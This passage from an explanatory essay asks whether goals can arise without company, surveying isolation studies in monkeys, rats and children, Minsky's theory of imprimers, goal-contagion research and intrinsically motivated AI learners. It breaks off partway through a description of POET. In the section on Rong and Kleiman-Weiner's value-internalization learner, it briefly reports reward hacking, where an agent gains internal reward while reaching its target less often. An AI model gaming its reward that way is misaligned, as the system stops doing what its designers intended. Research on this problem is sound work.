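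The effect of long-term loneliness on people is similarly unclear. In the scanner experiment by Tomova's team, people who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after ten hours alone, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. Loneliness might have dulled their desire. But they also responded less to pictures of food on an ordinary day, so perhaps they had always been less responsive to rewards and had become lonely as a result.

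Vitale and Smith (2022), in *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, describe lonely people as still wanting contact but expecting it to go badly. To an observer, this looks much like not caring. But because they still want contact, good experiences with other people could restore their motivation to seek it by changing their expectations.

Liu and colleagues' mice were adults that spent a few days alone, while Grammer and colleagues' mice were adolescents that spent weeks alone. Some of the difference between craving and withdrawal may therefore be due to age rather than the length of isolation.

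### Monkeys raised alone

The psychologist Harry Harlow carried out the most extreme experiments on early isolation, at the University of Wisconsin. In 1965, he, Robert Dodsworth and Margaret Harlow described rhesus monkeys that had lived in closed steel chambers from a few hours after birth, without seeing another monkey or a person. When the chambers were opened after three months, the monkeys went into a kind of shock, clutching themselves and rocking. One of the six refused to eat and died, and the researchers had to feed another by force. Within weeks, the survivors were playing with other young monkeys. Monkeys that had spent six months alone played very little, and those that had spent a year alone hardly played at all. The researchers stopped testing the last group early because normal monkeys kept attacking them.

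The shock of leaving isolation could briefly suppress even the desire for food, but the damage to social behaviour lasted much longer. Female monkeys raised in Harlow's laboratory without mothers or playmates rarely mated, and several of those that gave birth ignored or attacked their infants.

Yet the isolated monkeys could still learn. Once they got used to the testing apparatus, they solved problems for food about as well as other monkeys did. They evidently still wanted food, although they had spent the first months of their lives alone. Harlow's group concluded that isolation had harmed their intellects far less than their social lives.

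Some of the social damage was reversible. Putting isolates with normal monkeys of the same age had mostly failed because the normal monkeys attacked them. In 1971, Harlow and Stephen Suomi introduced females three months younger to four males that had been isolated for six months. The females were too young to be aggressive and clung to the males. Over about half a year, the males largely stopped rocking and clutching themselves, and they began to play. Fear may have been blocking a desire for contact that the males already had, or the females may have taught them to enjoy it. But there were only four males, they were still young, and playing is easier than mating or raising an infant. Vitale and Smith mention a similar recovery in chimpanzees, whose raised stress hormone levels fell when they returned to company.

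Milder isolation lets researchers measure how hard an animal will work. Lallai, Congiu and colleagues (2024), in *Social isolation postweaning alters reward-related dopamine dynamics in a region-specific manner*, housed male rats alone from weaning at three weeks old. Three weeks later, these rats learned to press a lever for food as quickly as rats that lived in groups, but then pressed less and earned fewer pellets, whether of ordinary food or chocolate. The two groups weighed the same, so hunger didn't explain the difference.

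Two further tests suggest that the isolated rats wanted food less strongly but still had it as a goal. When the experimenters made the other lever the one that worked, the isolated rats switched to it, though they took longer to earn their first pellet. When each pellet required more presses than the last, they gave up at about the same number of presses as the other rats, though they were slower to complete the longer rounds. Because they switched levers and kept pressing as the requirement rose, the isolated rats met much of the working test.

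The rats' brains recovered more slowly than the behaviour of Harlow's males. Dopamine in part of the frontal cortex rose sharply around mealtimes in group-housed rats but barely changed in isolated rats, even after four weeks back with their old cage-mates. Injecting dopamine into the area made isolated rats work harder for food.

Other studies of hardship early in life have found broadly similar results, but not consistently. Hanson, Williams and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Impact of Early Life Stress on Reward Circuit Function and Regulation* that early stress usually lowers rodents' motivation for food when it has any effect on it. Some experiments found no effect, and at least one found that early stress raised motivation in females. It can also be hard to tell how deprived the animals were. For example, when researchers take rat pups from their mother for a few hours a day, she nurses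 and grooms them more after they return.

### Foster care in Bucharest

Researchers cannot ethically isolate children for an experiment, but many children have grown up with too little care. Comparing them with other children is difficult, because whatever led their parents to give them up might also have affected their motivation. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this problem by assigning care at random. It recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months from six Romanian institutions and placed half with foster families. The rest received care as usual, which for most meant staying in an institution for several more years. The project also recruited 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

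Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018), in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, tested 136 of the project's participants at about the age of 12. Of these, 48 had gone to foster families, 42 had received care as usual and 46 had never lived in an institution. In the main task, a piñata with zero, one, two or four stars moved across a screen. A child who pressed a key at the right moment broke it open and won the stars, which counted towards a $10 prize. The researchers measured how much more accurate each child was when four stars were at stake than when none were.

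The children who had received care as usual improved less for the larger reward than the foster children (F(1,87) = 7.25, p = 0.009). This F value implies that the difference in care accounted for about 8% of the variation in improvement across the two groups, after allowing for age, sex and accuracy without a reward. The foster children did not differ detectably from those who had never lived in an institution. Among the children who had lived in an institution, those who had spent more of their lives there improved less (β = −0.37, a moderate association).

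A second task tested whether children picked up a repeating sequence of numbers without being told about it. Foster care helped here too, accounting for about 12% of the variation in performance (F(1,80) = 11.26), but this time the foster children still did worse than children who had always lived with families. Foster care made no detectable difference to symptoms of depression or to how well the children got on with others.

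The Bucharest result is much stronger evidence than earlier comparisons because the researchers assigned care at random. *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* (McCrory, Gerin and Viding, 2017) lists two brain-imaging studies in which children or adolescents from institutions responded less to rewards or happy faces. Neither could rule out differences that existed before the children entered care, and one compared only 12 adolescents with 11 others. The Bucharest result may understate the harm, since many of the children in care as usual later left their institutions. By age 12, the care-as-usual group had spent an average of 44% of their lives in institutions, compared with 15% for the foster children.

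However, the children in institutions lived among other children and saw staff every day. They lacked a steady caregiver and much attention from adults. The experiment therefore shows that a particular kind of relationship strengthens a child's response to rewards, but not what would happen to a child with no company at all.

Sheridan and colleagues suggest two reasons why caregivers matter. Caregivers supply most of a baby's early rewards, such as food, closeness and affection, and they respond to what the baby does. A baby that gets milk when it cries can learn that its actions bring results, but one that gets milk on a fixed schedule has less chance to learn this. If the second explanation is right, other people matter partly because human babies can't do much for themselves. An agent that can move about from the start could learn the same lesson from objects. The solitary learner's world,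 for instance, responds to what the learner does.

### Puzzles without a prize

Fifteen years before he described the isolated monkeys, Harlow had found evidence of a motive that seemed to need neither food nor company. In 1950, he, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held together by a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys got no food, water or other reward for opening it. After 12 days of practice, they were much better at opening it than four monkeys that had not practised. When the researchers then put food inside the puzzle, the monkeys did worse. In another experiment that year, two monkeys worked on and off at a six-part puzzle over ten hours, although they gradually slowed down.

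Harlow's team attributed this to a manipulation drive, and argued that it might be as basic as hunger. The monkeys worked towards something for its own sake, without needing encouragement, competition or approval from other animals. This is some evidence that a primate can take up a new activity, and perhaps acquire a new final goal, without any social reason.

The monkeys in Harlow's 1950 puzzle experiment had probably spent their early lives with mothers and troops. His laboratory relied on imported monkeys then, and only began raising infants apart from their mothers several years later. Laboratories of the time usually kept such monkeys in separate cages in a shared room, so they could probably still see and hear each other. At most, they were isolated when they were tested, so the experiment is not evidence about monkeys that grew up alone. A more informative experiment would give the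 same puzzle to monkeys just released from the steel isolation chambers.

Studies of mice offer a small hint about what such an experiment might find. Chang and colleagues found that adolescent mice explored objects more after a week alone than group-housed mice did. In Liu and colleagues' study, isolated adult mice were about as interested in an object as mice living in groups. Short isolation doesn't seem to make mice less curious about objects. But all these researchers supplied the puzzles and objects themselves. They tested whether animals would take an interest in something new, which doesn't show whether animals left alone would keep finding new things to do.

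### What else isolation takes away

A young monkey kept alone in a steel chamber has lost much more than the presence of other agents. Nobody holds it, it has almost nothing to look at or climb on, and it has no cue that a strange place is safe. Any of these losses could weaken its motivation.

In his best-known experiment, in the late 1950s, Harlow raised infant monkeys with two dummies, one of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time on the cloth dummy, even when only the wire one gave milk. In a strange room full of objects, an infant with its cloth dummy would cling to it for a while and then begin to explore, returning every so often. Without the dummy, infants tended to crouch, cry or freeze. They seem to have needed comfort before they could take an interest in the objects, but it didn't have to come from another agent, since a cloth dummy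 with no goals and nothing to teach was enough.

In the 1970s, William Mason and Gershon Berkson raised some infant monkeys with dummies that stood still and others with dummies that moved around the cage. Most of the infants with stationary dummies developed the rocking typical of isolated monkeys, while those with moving dummies did not. So at least one well-known symptom of social isolation seems to come from a lack of motion.

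Liu and colleagues found that adult mice appear to need touch to tell that others are present and to satisfy their social need. Vitale and Smith add that company protects against stress, since primates react less to something frightening when they are in a group than when they are alone. Lallai and colleagues acknowledge that isolation makes a rat's surroundings poorer in general, so their isolated rats may have worked less for food partly because they had grown up with little to do.

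Better experiments could separate these factors further, for example by giving isolated rats toys, warmth and somewhere to hide, but they would still be experiments on rats. Vitale and Smith explain that social species came to find company rewarding because groups helped their ancestors to avoid predators, find food and raise young. Their brains also came to rely on company while growing, much as a kitten's brain relies on light. A kitten that can't see out of one eye for its first few months may never see properly with that eye, because its brain needed the light to finish wiring itself. The harm done by depriving a growing animal of light or company doesn't show that an AI would need either one to develop goals or plan well.

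The evidence that isolation weakens goals has the same problem. Isolated rats work less for chocolate, and children who spent years in institutions respond less to a prize, but both have brains that develop with the help of care. A mind with no set point for company and no need for a caregiver might still want little, but for a different reason. The goals that survive isolation are more informative. Harlow's monkeys spent months in a steel chamber without the company their brains relied on, and they still learned how to get food.

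## Where do goals come from that do not serve older goals?

Harlow's isolated monkeys wanted food from birth, so learning to solve problems for it only gave them new ways to get something they already wanted. It is harder to explain how a creature comes to want something that serves none of its existing goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked "How do we get new goals that are not subgoals of existing ones?" in *Attachments and Goals* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. He didn't recall much discussion of this question in academic psychology books. He proposed that people get such goals from only a few other people.

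### Carol and the mud cake

Minsky imagines a girl called Carol playing alone with a fork, a spoon, a cup and some mud. She wants to make a pretend cake. The mud slips through the fork, which frustrates her, but the spoon works, which pleases her. She has learned this without a teacher, and next time she will probably start with the spoon.

Then a stranger tells her she is being naughty. Carol gets scared and runs to find her mother. She may avoid that spot in future, and many such scares might make her less adventurous, but Minsky doesn't expect her to think any worse of filling cups with mud.

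Her mother scolds her too, for the mess she has made of her clothes and face. This time Carol feels ashamed, and she concludes she shouldn't have wanted to play with mud. If her mother had praised her, she would have felt proud and become keener on that kind of play.

According to Minsky, people learn how to reach goals by trial and error, but learn which goals to have from the praise and blame of people they are attached to. He called such a person an "imprimer", after the imprinting that makes goslings follow their parents. He avoided the usual word, "caregiver", because the psychiatrist John Bowlby had found that children also become attached to people who have never fed or looked after them, including other children. According to Bowlby, how quickly and intensely the person responds to the child matters more.

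On this theory, Carol's brain raises the priority of whatever she is doing only when it detects both praise and an imprimer, a person she is attached to. If praise alone were enough, any stranger could change what a child wanted and get her to do whatever he liked. Minsky thought that evolution would have favoured children who could resist this. An imaginary student in the chapter objects that compliments work on him even when they come from people he doesn't respect. Minsky replies that people can learn the same thing in several ways, and that attachment is only part of the explanation. He admits that he knows of no brain research that has found the mechanism, and he ends the chapter by saying that his ideas might or might not be right.

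Carol was trying to fill the cup before her mother said anything about it, so her mother's praise didn't give her the goal. Minsky suggests that it may have started as a casual urge to play with whatever was nearby. Since praise promotes a goal that Carol already has, the theory still has to include another source of goals. Watching people seems to be one. Carol is making a cake because she has seen her mother make one, so even when she plays alone, her goal comes partly from someone else. A child who had never seen anyone bake might still dig in the mud, but she would hardly think of making a cake.

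Minsky also explains how people learn to manage without their imprimers. An older child can predict what an absent parent would say about a new idea, and feel proud or ashamed as a result. If she gains control over this inner model, she can praise herself and so choose which of her goals to promote. This would explain how a castaway could keep acquiring new goals for years. A child who grew up alone would have nobody to model. She might still become attached to an object that couldn't praise her, since newly hatched birds will attach themselves to a cardboard box or a red balloon.

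Minsky's best evidence was that separation from an imprimer can harm a child's development. The Bucharest project has since provided better evidence of such harm, but it measured how strongly children responded to a prize rather than whether they acquired new ends.

### Do people catch goals from each other?

If people get new ends from others, experiments should be able to detect it. Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004), in *Goal Contagion*, proposed that people automatically take up goals they infer from other people's behaviour. They gave 83 Dutch students a short story about Johan, who is planning a holiday with friends. In one version he works on a farm beforehand, which implies that he wants money, and in the other he does voluntary work. The students then read that they could do another task for money if they had enough time left after a clicking task.

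The students who said they were short of money cleared the message in an average of 8.1 seconds if they had read about the farm and 11.2 seconds if they had read about the voluntary work. Those who had read about the farm also finished the clicking task about 11 seconds sooner. The story made no detectable difference to students who had enough money.

Johan picked up farm work and the students clicked on boxes, so they weren't simply copying him. In another experiment, men who had read about a man trying to seduce a woman gave more help than other men did to a female student, but not to a male student. In a further experiment, the effect on helping a woman lasted through a five-minute delay. This flexibility and persistence are among the features one would expect of a goal.

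But Aarts and colleagues chose goals that their participants probably had already. Johan's story affected only students who needed money, so it may have reminded them of an old goal instead of giving them a new one. People also usually want money as a means to something else. Even if the results are reliable, they are weak evidence that people adopt final goals from each other.

Later work casts doubt on whether they are reliable. *When your goals inspire my goals* (Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered experiments with 840 students in total. Participants who read about a student taking a supermarket job readily inferred that the student wanted money. In the last experiment, 300 participants could then earn tickets for a €50 prize draw, but those who had read about the job worked no harder for them than the others did. When the researchers added 78 people they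 had excluded from the main analysis, the results were about five to seven times as likely if the story had no effect as if it had one.

In *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021), some of the same researchers later combined 48 results from 4,751 participants and found a small average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Journals tend to publish positive results, and one correction for this halved the estimate to 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.32. Automatic goal contagion may therefore be very weak or not exist. This doesn't rule out slower kinds of influence, such as years of living with a parent who loves music.

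A few studies bear on Minsky's rule about strangers. Loersch (2008) linked goal contagion to whether people belong to the same group, and *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Automatic Goal Contagion* reports that in one experiment it was stronger when the other person seemed psychologically closer. Both results fit the idea that people are choosy about whose goals they adopt. But they concern people watching or reading about someone else, whereas Minsky's rule is about praise, and other researchers have had trouble finding goal contagion at all.

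### Copying the useless steps

Children's imitation is a much more robust effect. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything. When it was transparent and they could see which steps were useless, the chimpanzees left those steps out but the children still copied them.

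Researchers call this over-imitation. *'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies across species, age groups and cultures. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found over-imitation even in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and didn't interact with the person they copied, though some of it in other studies could come from children's wish to do well in front of an experimenter.

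A child may copy an adult's unnecessary tap on a box. Whether she has acquired a new end depends on why she taps. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that watching an adult's deliberate actions distorts children's beliefs about what causes what. If so, the child taps because she thinks it helps her get a treat, and she has learned a mistaken means. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes another view, that children copy unnecessary actions because they want to belong. In that case the tap is a means to belonging, which she wanted before she saw the box.

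Neither explanation involves a new final goal. Hoehl and colleagues also discuss the possibility that children treat the useless step as a norm, part of the proper way to open the box. A child who wanted to open the box properly even with no one watching and no treat inside would have something much closer to a new final goal.

The motives may also change with experience. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children at first copied kind and unkind adults equally, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Perhaps they first try to learn how the box works, and only then act on social preferences.

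### A caregiver's reward inside the learner

In experiments with artificial learners, researchers can observe the whole process that turns a temporary reward into a lasting one. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) starts from a problem that Minsky's theory also faces. If a child does something only because her mother rewards it, she should stop when her mother leaves.

Their learner moves around a grid of 25 squares, one of which is green and three of which are blocked. It loses 0.045 points of reward for each step forward. At first, a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square. If that square is four steps ahead, the learner loses 0.18 points on the way and gains 0.22 overall, ignoring discounting. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The learner then only loses points by making the same walk, so it does better by staying where it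 is. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an extra neural network, which they trained on the caregiver's rewards. The network looks at the learner's situation and action and predicts how much the caregiver would give. When the caregiver is absent, the learner receives this prediction as its reward. Its total reward at each step is:

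U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the predicted one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This resembles Minsky's inner model of an absent parent, except that the learner can't use it to choose which goals to promote.

With the extra network, the learner kept going to the green square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed. It could also learn in new surroundings using only its internal reward. After training on grids with one blocked square, it practised on grids with five, and did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left and about as well as one that still received the real rewards. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached a goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that player's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner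 report that the learner internalized this helpful behaviour too.

The method failed when the network had too little data. Trained on a twelfth of the original amount, it predicted rewards in the wrong places. The learner earned increasing internal reward while reaching the green square less often, and in one example it moved in loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner treat this as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It is also a way to acquire an aim that nobody had before. Children, too, may come to value some things because they misunderstood their parents.

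The trained learner is a fairly good example of a new final goal. Once the caregiver has gone, reaching the green square earns no praise and serves no other need, yet the learner still goes around obstacles to get there and incurs a penalty for every step. But the network stops changing when the caregiver leaves, so this design doesn't keep giving the learner new goals.

The caregiver also may not have to be an agent. In most of these experiments it only sends a number, and a machine that sent 0.4 at the green square for a while and then broke down would have trained the network equally well. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner emphasize people because most surroundings leave open what is worth doing. In a video game, for example, a player can try to get a high score, finish quickly or explore every corner. They doubt that differences in physical surroundings are enough to explain why people value such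 different things. This is a good reason to think that company makes goals more varied, but the first person to play a game for speed can't have got the idea from another player.

### New ends without company

In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can persist after the purpose it first served is gone. He called this functional autonomy. A man might go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea when he no longer needs the money. If this happens, any instrumental goal could become a final one, and a solitary creature would have many instrumental goals.

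Simple reward learning doesn't turn a means into an end. The learner that came to value a key because it opened the door to food would lose interest if the food disappeared. Under the same rule that taught it these values, the first visit without food would reduce the value of eating to zero, the next would do the same for unlocking the door, and after five visits the key would be worthless again. Papineau's animals similarly stop caring about a landmark once food no longer follows it. For a means to become an end, something has to maintain its value after the rewards stop.

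The extra network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner could do this. If a solitary learner had such a network and trained it on the rewards from its charging spots, it might keep visiting a spot that had permanently stopped working. Evolution could have a similar effect. In Singh and colleagues' search, the best agents found opening boxes rewarding before the boxes contained any food.

New goals might also come from conflict between old ones. An infant wants to stay near her mother and to explore. Whenever she satisfies one desire, the other grows, so she may go back and forth without satisfying either for long. If she learns that a smile from across the room is nearly as reassuring as being held, she can explore and feel safe at the same time. She may then start to seek smiles, and later approval in general. As these new goals come into conflict, she may look for broader ones that satisfy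 several at once.

The infant's example involves her mother, but the mechanism requires only two competing drives. Suppose the solitary learner had a drive to explore as well as a need for charge. Exploring would use up its charge, and sitting at a charging spot would leave it with nothing to explore. Searching for new charging spots would serve both drives, so it might adopt that as a goal.

But the search would still be a means to two older goals. It would become a final goal only if the learner kept searching when doing so no longer served either. Conflict also doesn't have to produce a new goal. Spurrett's thirsty animal can settle a conflict by adding up how much each option would relieve its needs and going to the fruit.

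Play is a better source of arbitrary goals. A child walking across a square may decide to step only on the white tiles. This doesn't get her across any faster, but if a puddle covers one tile she will look for another route, and she will probably give up the game if lunch is ready. Her goal seems to pass the working test, although it may last only a minute.

The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz reported in 2023 that four- and five-year-olds fetched and searched for things efficiently when they had a job to do, but put in needless effort when they were playing. Minsky similarly thought that play only looks aimless, and that its purposes become obvious when an adult tries to drag a child away.

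If Carol's goal of filling cups with mud counts as a new end, so does the other child's goal of stepping on white tiles. A sceptic could object that the child steps on the tiles because it's fun, so her goal serves an older desire for fun, but the same objection applies to Carol, who could be filling cups because praise makes her proud. Both children inherited a capacity to enjoy something and came to pursue a particular outcome that they didn't inherit.

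Chu and Schulz's study shows that children will take on goals that bring no obvious benefit. It doesn't show that a child raised without other people would play this way, because the children in the study had grown up with others and an experimenter was running the session. The ability to invent games may depend on having learned some from other people.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which gives other people a limited role in human motivation. The theory lists three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness, which is the need to feel connected to others. Because people often do things for their own sake while alone, such as hiking or playing solitaire, Deci and Ryan concluded that relatedness matters less directly to this kind of motivation than the other two needs. They gave it a larger role in explaining why people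 take on values that they wouldn't have found interesting by themselves. This fits Minsky's account of why Carol might come to value tidiness, but it suggests that she didn't need her mother to make her enjoy the mud.

### A rock in a loving family

All the social explanations assume that the learner cares about other people's reactions. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner state this assumption. Their learner counts the caregiver's reward as part of its own from the start, and they don't try to explain why.

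The same assumption came up in a debate about whether people could raise an AI as they raise a child. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than what it is made of or which algorithm it uses. Steven Byrnes, who took a middle position on Turner's claim about reward, commented: "Let's raise a rock in a loving human family. Oops, it just sits there." Viteri replied that he was talking about an AI, not a rock.

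Byrnes then suggested an AI that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chessboard and spends the next ten years playing chess against itself. It would learn nothing except chess, however loving its family was. Human children mostly play together because they want to, which Byrnes attributes to a play drive in their brains rather than to their surroundings. A child without that drive could live in the same house and have a very different childhood.

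Viteri accepted that the programmer has to put something in, but thought it could be fairly light, such as arranging how the AI interacts with its surroundings. That seems too optimistic if the aim is for the AI to adopt its family's values. The chess program could interact with the family all day and still have no reason to care whether they were pleased.

In essays published in 2025, Byrnes tried to describe what human children have that the chess program lacks. He proposed that people have innate social drives, including one he calls approval reward, which makes a person feel good when she expects others to think well of her, even when she only imagines their opinion. He argued that this is why people can feel proud of an ambitious project years before it succeeds. On this view, Carol's mother can change what Carol wants because Carol was born with a brain that rewards her for pleasing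 certain people. Like Minsky's imprimers, approval reward is a hypothetical mechanism that nobody has yet identified in the brain. The cells that Liu and colleagues found make mice seek contact, which is quite different from wanting to be admired.

Byrnes's objection counts against the idea that company can create goals in any object. Solitude can't either, since a rock left alone on an island develops no goals. The child on the white tiles needs a brain that makes pointless challenges enjoyable, just as Carol needs one that makes her mother's praise enjoyable.

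A programmer could give the solitary learner a drive to win approval or reward it for getting better at things. The approval drive would be useless, because the learner has never met anyone whose approval it could win or even imagine. If it were rewarded for getting better at things, it could start by practicing with the stones and branches.

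## Can an artificial learner keep inventing goals by itself?

Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs that earn reward for getting better at things, often without telling them what to get better at. Many of these programs learn alone in simple simulated worlds. They are the most direct evidence about whether a learner can find new goals alone, although their designers usually decided in advance what could count as a goal.

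### How a program sets its own goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) reviews programs of this kind and describes their shared design. The program has a goal space, which contains every goal it can represent. For the solitary learner, this might be all the places where it could put a certain stone. A generator picks one of them, such as a spot beside the nearest charging point. A policy then chooses actions that suit both the situation and the goal. Finally, the program rewards itself, for instance with one point if the stone ends up within a step of the chosen spot and nothing otherwise. It adjusts its policy to earn more points, and the generator picks again.

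The program can also learn from failed attempts. If the stone ends up under a tree instead, the program can treat the attempt as a success at a different goal, putting the stone under the tree.

Nobody has to give the program its goals the way a driver gives a route planner a destination. If the policy is flexible enough, the program may also carry the stone around a fallen branch, as the working test for a goal requires. It won't keep this goal for long, because the generator soon picks another, but the child who steps only on white tiles doesn't keep her goal for long either.

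Even when a program selects its own goals, its designer may have decided much about what those goals can be. Colas and colleagues call such a program autotelic, but they list three other things it could learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions correspond to valid goals, and how to tell whether it has succeeded. Engineers usually settle these in advance. In the stone example, the programmer decided that goals are places for a stone, so the program can never aim to get out of the wind.

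Some programs get less help. Suppose the solitary learner has ten numbered skills that are initially meaningless. It picks a number and moves around, and a second network tries to predict the number from where the learner ends up. The learner earns reward when the prediction is right, so it does best if each number leads somewhere different. Skill 3 might come to mean going to the northern charging spot and skill 7 climbing the hill, although nobody chose those destinations. Colas and colleagues count methods like this as completely autotelic because the program learns both its goals and the test for reaching them. But in this example the designer still set the number of skills and chose to reward making them easy to tell apart.

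In their work on defining open-ended learning, Sigaud and colleagues classify learners by where their goals come from. An extrinsic agent gets its goals from an external process. An autotelic agent generates its goals entirely through its own internal process. A teachable agent also has an internal process, but other agents can influence that process through demonstrations, instructions or feedback. A solitary learner could be autotelic, but even if its program allowed for teaching, no other agent would be there to teach it.

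Two years earlier, *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) had compared several kinds of artificial learner with a checklist based on how children learn. It treated autotelic agents as isolated but still credited them with open-ended learning. The later definition is stricter, because an agent can choose its own goals for ever and always choose from the same limited set.

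### Choosing goals by progress

A program with thousands of possible goals needs a way to choose among them. If it picks at random, it wastes time on goals that are trivial or impossible. It could favour goals it reaches about half the time, but some of those may depend on luck. For example, if a charging spot is full on half of all mornings, the goal of finding it full will look moderately difficult however long the program practises.

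Learning progress avoids this problem. It is the recent change in a program's competence at a goal, where competence is the share of attempts that succeed:

progress = |competence now − competence earlier|

A common rule is to pick each goal in proportion to the learner's progress on it. Suppose the solitary learner has three goals: stacking two stones, reaching the hilltop, and moving a boulder that is too heavy for it.

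| Goal | Competence earlier | Competence now | Progress | Share of picks | Share if a fifth of picks are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% | 83% |
| Reaching | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% |
| Moving the boulder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 7% |

Stacking accounts for 0.20 of the total progress of 0.21, so the learner picks it about 95% of the time. The rule counts drops in competence as well as gains, which helps the learner recover skills it is forgetting. If practice at something else later reduced competence at stacking from 0.50 to 0.35, stacking would have a progress of 0.15 and the learner would return to it.

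The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding programs for improving their predictions. According to Colas and colleagues, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested in 2007 that programs could instead be rewarded for getting better at reaching goals.

If the learner keeps practising, its competence at stacking and reaching will eventually level off near 1.00, and it will still be unable to move the boulder. Progress is then zero for all three goals, so the rule no longer favours any of them. Random picks keep the learner practising, but only on the same three goals. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes an autotelic agent as moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every skill it can achieve.

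A learner may make no progress on a goal now but be able to learn it later. One that has never stacked two stones has made no progress on a tower of five, so the rule gives it no reason to try building one. Once it can stack two, it might quickly learn to build the tower. This is one reason designers have the learner pick some goals at random.

A learner that has mastered everything in its goal space could get new goals in two ways. In what Sigaud and colleagues call a first-order problem, all the goals come from one fixed space, as with the learner that aims for ever taller towers and never runs out of trivial new goals. In a second-order problem, new goal spaces also keep appearing, each with new goals of its own. The solitary learner might start with goals about where its stones are, then come to care about how dry a shelter stays, and later about how long a wall lasts. Sigaud and colleagues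 admit that new spaces can be trivial too, and add that a learner can build new spaces from its own experience only if its world is rich enough.

### Curiosity without a score

A simpler way to keep a lone program active is to reward it for being surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Their program predicted what it would see after each action, and its reward was the size of its error:

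reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action, f is the program's prediction, and φ(xₜ₊₁) is a numerical summary of the screen that follows. As the program learns to predict a situation, the situation stops being rewarding, so the program has to find another.

Burda and colleagues hid the score from the program. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because a program that earns a point for every moment it stays alive can do well at some games without any curiosity.

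Even so, the curious program outscored one acting at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how it summarized the screen. In Super Mario Bros. it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern. Losing restores the full wall, which the program could already predict, so it learned to avoid losing even though nobody had rewarded it for survival.

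In some games, such as Atlantis, the program did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute this partly to scores that had little to do with exploring. They also suggest that it succeeded in other games partly because designers arrange levels so that players keep meeting new things as they improve. A program rewarded for surprise will therefore tend to progress through the levels too. Its only companions were scripted opponents, but people had designed the games to keep other people interested, so its success is weaker evidence about what a lone learner would do in a natural landscape.

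It is also unclear whether the program had goals. Colas and colleagues separate rewards for surprise from rewards for reaching self-chosen goals, because a program can seek surprise without representing any particular outcome as its target. Curiosity of this kind is more like a drive, such as hunger, than a goal. It can keep a solitary learner exploring, and the learner may find possible goals as a result, but the learner needs some other mechanism to adopt them.

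A program with this kind of curiosity can also get stuck. If it is rewarded for surprise, it might watch a television showing random images forever, because it can never predict the next one. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. A program without curiosity never found the reward, while curious programs typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually succeeded.

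A program that sought learning progress should lose interest in the television, because its predictions wouldn't improve. Another solution is to estimate how much of an error is due to chance and ignore that part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this worked much better than simple curiosity when Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros. included a source of noise. Two other standard methods were still vulnerable when the program's own actions set off the noise. The solitary learner might face a similar trap if stones it threw into a storm landed somewhere different every time.

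### A world that keeps producing new problems

A learner that has run out of things to master might start again if its world changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that keeps changing the world. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. Once the walker can cross it, POET creates new courses by randomly adding or enlarging obstacles such as gaps, stumps and steps. It keeps only courses on which a walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out those that are far too hard or too easy. Among these, it favours the ones that differ most from earlier courses. Each course has its own walker, and POET regularly checks whether a walker trained on another course would do better there.

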